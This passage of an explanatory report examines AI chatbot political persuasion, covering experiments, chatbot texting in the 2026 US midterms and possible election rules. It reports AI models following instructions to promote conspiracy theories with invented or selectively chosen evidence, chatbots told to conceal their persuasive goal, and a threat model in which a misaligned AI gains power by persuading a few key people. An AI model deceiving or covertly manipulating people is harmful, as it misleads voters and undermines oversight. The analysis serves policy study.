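The scarcity of attention has the best support. Ben Tappin, who worked on both the Science study and the expert experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the total effect of a message depends on how many people encounter it as well as how much it moves each of them. In the expert experiments, the AI moved opinion a little under twice as far as the canvassers did, so a canvassing team that held twice as many conversations would have a slightly larger total effect. The number of people a campaign reaches can easily vary a hundredfold. Attention is less of an obstacle for chatbots that people already use, although the eight-week field experiment found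 that covert arguments in everyday use had little effect.

Competition limits influence only if both sides can use equally good systems. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even then, the companies supplying those systems would gain leverage because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A chatbot's influence also depends on what the conversation replaces. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin recommends always asking "Compared to what?" If a voter would otherwise have talked to a human canvasser for the same party, the chatbot adds only the difference between its effect and the canvasser's.

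The sceptics have therefore shown that persuasive ability can fail to produce influence, but not that it always will. One of them, Sacha Altay, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, described the effects in the 2025 papers as much bigger than those of classic campaigns and closer to those of "experts talking with people one on one" in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* Campaigns have never had enough experts to talk to everyone. If millions of voters were willing to talk to an AI, it would give a campaign more influence than any human team could, even if it were only as persuasive as a human expert.

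Altay commented on the size of the effects and made no forecast for elections. In 2023, Altay, Simon and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. That argument predates both papers and concerns a different problem, so it is not Mercier's verdict on them.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

The midterms were an early test of whether campaigns could turn this ability into votes. The campaigns that CBS News describes gave a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, then let it hold text conversations, potentially thousands a day. The software recorded what voters cared about and in some cases tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia, used the chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI". He said he used them to make people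 feel heard. That may help a campaign, but it is not the kind of persuasion the experiments measured.

Few voters took part. Tadepalli reports that in the campaign with a 1.7% response rate, only 10–20% of those who answered stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand people targeted.

Tadepalli accepts that frontier models are superhuman persuaders in experiments but argues that this ability has not carried over to the real world. Participants in a study have agreed to give a chatbot their attention and tend to trust it, whereas a canvasser has to work to keep a voter's attention. Besides the midterms, Tadepalli cites covert foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write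 replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

### What the absence of visible effects can show

The lack of an observed effect is informative only if people would probably have noticed one, and they would probably not have noticed a small influence on elections. Even a randomised trial comparing voters a campaign had targeted with voters it had left alone would need about 44 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain of 0.03 percentage points in the earlier worked example.

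Tadepalli's comparison of polls with results relies on advertisements instead of chatbots. Tadepalli also assumes that AI persuasion would appear as a late swing that the polls partly missed, but voters persuaded before the final polls would have told pollsters their new choice.

The foreign operations mostly failed to find an audience, which supports the argument about attention. However, the operations in that first report used models from 2024 or earlier, when the evidence still suggested that AI was about as persuasive as humans. They also mainly published posts instead of holding conversations, and OpenAI can report only the operations it detects.

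If chatbots had moved much of the electorate several points towards one party, campaigns would probably have noticed and rushed to buy more of them. There is no sign that this happened, which is good evidence against a dramatic influence so far. It is weaker evidence about later elections, because campaigns were still experimenting with chatbots in 2026 and few voters had a long conversation with one.

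Election results cannot test the fear that an AI might gain power by persuading a small number of important people. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the head of an AI company would be an obvious target and that an AI could back several ambitious politicians and wait for one to succeed. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such a system could also influence a person's allies, constituents and social media. The LessWrong essay discusses the objection that societies notice attempts to gain power and push back.

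Mass reach would not matter in this scenario, so the sceptics' best argument does not apply. The experiments nonetheless offer little support for the scenario, since they measured short conversations about policy or small donations, and a chief executive would have advisers and much more at stake. The quiz experiment is closer in one respect because it involved repeated contact, and the AI became less persuasive over time. But it tested how well a 2024 model could influence quiz answers, which is a poor guide to how persuasive a far more capable system would be with someone who relied on it every day.

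## What the findings imply for election rules

No democracy forbids campaigns from persuading people. Calls for rules on political chatbots mostly concern manipulation, meaning influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. This definition is much easier to apply to a forged video than to the conversations in the 2025 experiments.

### A polite conversation with some false claims

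The typical chatbot in those experiments was courteous and made many factual claims, some of them false. Its choice of facts favoured one side. It gave reasons, so it did not bypass anyone's judgement. But nobody can check a dozen claims during an eight-minute chat, and a false claim misleads people even if nobody intended it to.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist misleading arguments better than sound ones. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. An AI fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale and arguing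 against it lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally unbiased.

The chatbot arguing for the theory could persuade people without many falsehoods. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in that experiment, it raised belief by 10.7 points by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a tactic that philosophers and psychologists call paltering.

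Campaign leaflets also use selected true facts to mislead, but their readers know who printed them and can allow for what is missing. In the candidate experiments, the researchers described the AI as neutral, so participants had no reason to make that allowance. One-sided selection is therefore ordinary advocacy when a chatbot openly works for a campaign, but much closer to manipulation when the chatbot is presented as neutral. False claims are a problem in both cases, although a campaign that did not know its chatbot was making them looks more careless than dishonest.

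In their commentary on the two papers, Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to include disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, openness about the aims of post-training, and limits on political outreach. They do not work out the details, and most experiments testing these ideas came later.

### Disclosing the AI and disclosing its purpose

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to make almost no difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies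 rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

That experiment used written messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested live conversations with 1,500 British adults, using 60 of the policy positions from the Hackenburg study. All participants talked to the same chatbot, presented as campaign outreach. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card and banner. A third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure.

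| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in persuasion, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label against no label | 0.1 (−1.7 to 2.0) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label against "human expert" label | −1.0 (−2.9 to 0.8) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label against no label | 0.1 (−2.0 to 2.1) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label with purpose and instructions against AI label alone | −6.8 (−9.3 to −4.4) |

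The differences are adjusted estimates from each study's statistical model. The intervals are 95%, except in the third row, where the interval is 90%.

The label failed in the British experiment partly because people already knew they had talked to an AI. At least 98% in every group knew this, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labels do more when the origin of the content affects its value as evidence, as it does for a photograph but not necessarily for an argument. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels reduced belief in the claims that AI-generated images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments.

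Disclosing the chatbot's purpose had a large effect, but an ordinary legal notice may achieve less. Participants learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which is alarming in itself, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that detail from the effect of the rest of the card. A campaign that complied with a disclosure law would have no such instructions to reveal. In the conspiracy experiment described earlier, a plain warning that the AI would try to change people's minds made little difference to its persuasive effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved it, so the two results may not conflict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to such notices, and that a campaign could write a misleading one unless someone audits it.

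Such a notice also makes both true and false arguments less persuasive. That is a drawback if the aim is to improve voters' beliefs, but less of one if it is to let them decide how much weight to give an advocate.

### Requiring accuracy

Accuracy rules address false claims directly. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly changed how well it argued against them. In the fourth experiment, they gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and relied on the developers' built-in safeguards.

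| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief, in scale points | Share of checked claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 attempted the task in 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, while the other three newer models attempted it in 88% to 97%. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but in early 2026 most had not.

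The two-thirds reduction would probably not carry over to elections. It occurred partly because GPT-4o, when restricted to accurate information, refused to argue for the theory or argued against it in about 15% of conversations. In the rest, it had too little true evidence to support a false conclusion, and its effect was 64% of the standard model's. But both sides of a debate about lower taxes or a particular candidate can draw on plenty of true facts. The chatbots in the candidate experiments persuaded people even though they were already instructed to be fact-based.

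An accuracy rule would therefore remove false claims and leave most political persuasion alone, in keeping with the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. It would do little about one-sided selection of facts, and it would require someone to decide which political claims are true. Governments are poorly placed to do that during an election, and in the United States the First Amendment protects much false political speech.

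### What rules on developers can reach

Vargiu and Nai argue that regulation should cover how companies train and optimise their models as well as what the models tell people. The British policy experiments partly support this argument, since post-training produced their largest gains in persuasiveness. It would therefore be useful for a regulator to know whether a company had trained its model to change political opinions.

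A persuasive chatbot doesn't have to come from a large company. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with modest equipment can then download and run a small model, retrain it to persuade, and remove any safeguards. The developer cannot see these uses or withdraw the model afterwards.

Retraining considerably narrows the gap in persuasiveness between open and commercial models. In the Hackenburg study, open models with a second model choosing their replies came within 0.2 points of what commercial models achieved without one. Model size adds fairly little, so a campaign or foreign government that wanted to avoid the rules would lose little persuasive power by using an open model. Disclosing the aims of post-training would also leave out a campaign's own instructions, which can make a chatbot more persuasive without any training.

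Rules on large developers are better suited to preventing a company from slanting a chatbot that millions of people already use than to controlling people who use open models to persuade voters. An open model has no built-in audience, so its operator has to reach voters through phone networks, messaging services or advertisements. Rules on those channels apply whichever model is used.

### Outreach and the incentive to hide

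Limits on outreach would target the step campaigns find hardest, getting voters to talk to a chatbot. They would also restrict political speech most directly. A cap on automated messages would affect a poorly funded challenger as well as a party that can pay human canvassers, and the response rates from 2026 provide little evidence of a harm large enough to justify it.

Voters' disapproval might restrain campaigns even without a legal limit. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to discuss it. The researchers varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

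Using AI worsened five of the six judgements measured. On seven-point scales, people rated the outreach about 0.6 points less acceptable in both countries and the organisation behind it about half a point worse. They also said they were more likely to avoid the campaign in future. But they were no less willing to take part, perhaps because few wanted to talk to an opposing campaign anyway.

Campaigns could easily miss this damage to their reputation, since participation figures would look normal. Those that noticed it would have a reason to hide their use of AI and an even stronger reason to hide the AI's purpose. In the British disclosure experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions were less persuaded, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties for the campaign. A campaign that voluntarily disclosed both the AI and its purpose would be at a disadvantage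 against a rival that did not, so disclosure probably has to be compulsory to become common.

Both experiments leave out the risk of exposure. If voters severely punish a campaign when they discover a concealed chatbot, hiding it could be a worse strategy than disclosing it. The survey also measured reactions to a description of outreach from an opposing campaign, and voters may mind less when their own party contacts them.

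### What the law covers

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

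A campaign chatbot that poses as neutral might count as deceptive, but the harm condition is harder to meet. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part I*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms among the relevant ones, and a changed vote does not fit easily into any of these. The ban, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, probably doesn't apply to the polite, partly inaccurate conversation described above.

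The Act's high-risk category is a closer match. According to *Recital 62*, the category includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but not back-office campaign tools whose output voters never see. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. A campaign's persuasive chatbot clearly belongs in this category. A general-purpose assistant that its owner has quietly slanted is harder to classify because the category depends on the system's intended use.

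These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, before the duties start.

The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the postponement leaves the AI Act's main disclosure rule in place. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. This kind of disclosure made no measurable difference in the British experiment.

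The EU's separate law on political advertising comes closer to the kind that did. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires publishers to label political advertisements and name their sponsors. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state that it does not govern AI chatbots. Its text is broader than that suggests, since it defines political advertising as messages spread "by any means" and includes a party's in-house work. If a party pays a company to run a persuasive chatbot, the company would therefore seem to have to label the chatbot's messages. It is less clear whether a party that runs its own chatbot must do the same, because the duty falls on publishers who provide advertising as a service. The regulation does not restrict what advertisements say, so it does not prevent false claims.

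American law is patchier. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the federal law on robocalls, which generally requires the recipient's prior consent. The ruling does not cover typed conversations. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot online to influence a vote while intending to mislead people about its artificial identity, but an operator can comply by disclosing the bot. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2023 would have required labels on AI-generated content, but neither passed, as Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes.

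### Acting before effects are visible

The main argument for acting early is that an effect too small for researchers to detect could still decide a very close election, so a legislature that waits for visible harm will act only after a large effect has occurred. Legislation is also slow. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its duties for systems that influence voting will start about three and a half years later, when chatbots will have improved a lot.

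The opposing argument is that survey experiments can direct legislators to the wrong problem. Because these experiments ensure that people talk to the chatbot, they draw attention to what happens in a conversation and away from how few voters have one. The AI label is an example of a plausible rule that did not work as intended. Legislators required it before anyone had tested such a label in persuasive chatbot conversations, and it turned out not to make those conversations less persuasive. The label may still be worth having, since people can reasonably want to know what they are talking to.

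Rules can also suppress legitimate speech without banning it. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, and both blamed the EU's political advertising regulation. Smaller parties and civic groups that had relied on cheap online advertising lost it. Strict duties for chatbots could have a similar effect, including on public bodies that want to use chatbots to inform people.

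These objections are strongest against limits on outreach, which make sense only if chatbots reach and persuade many voters. A rule that political chatbots must disclose their sponsor and purpose is easier to defend, because the case for it does not depend on how many voters chatbots persuade. Voters who know that a campaign runs a chatbot can allow for what it leaves out.
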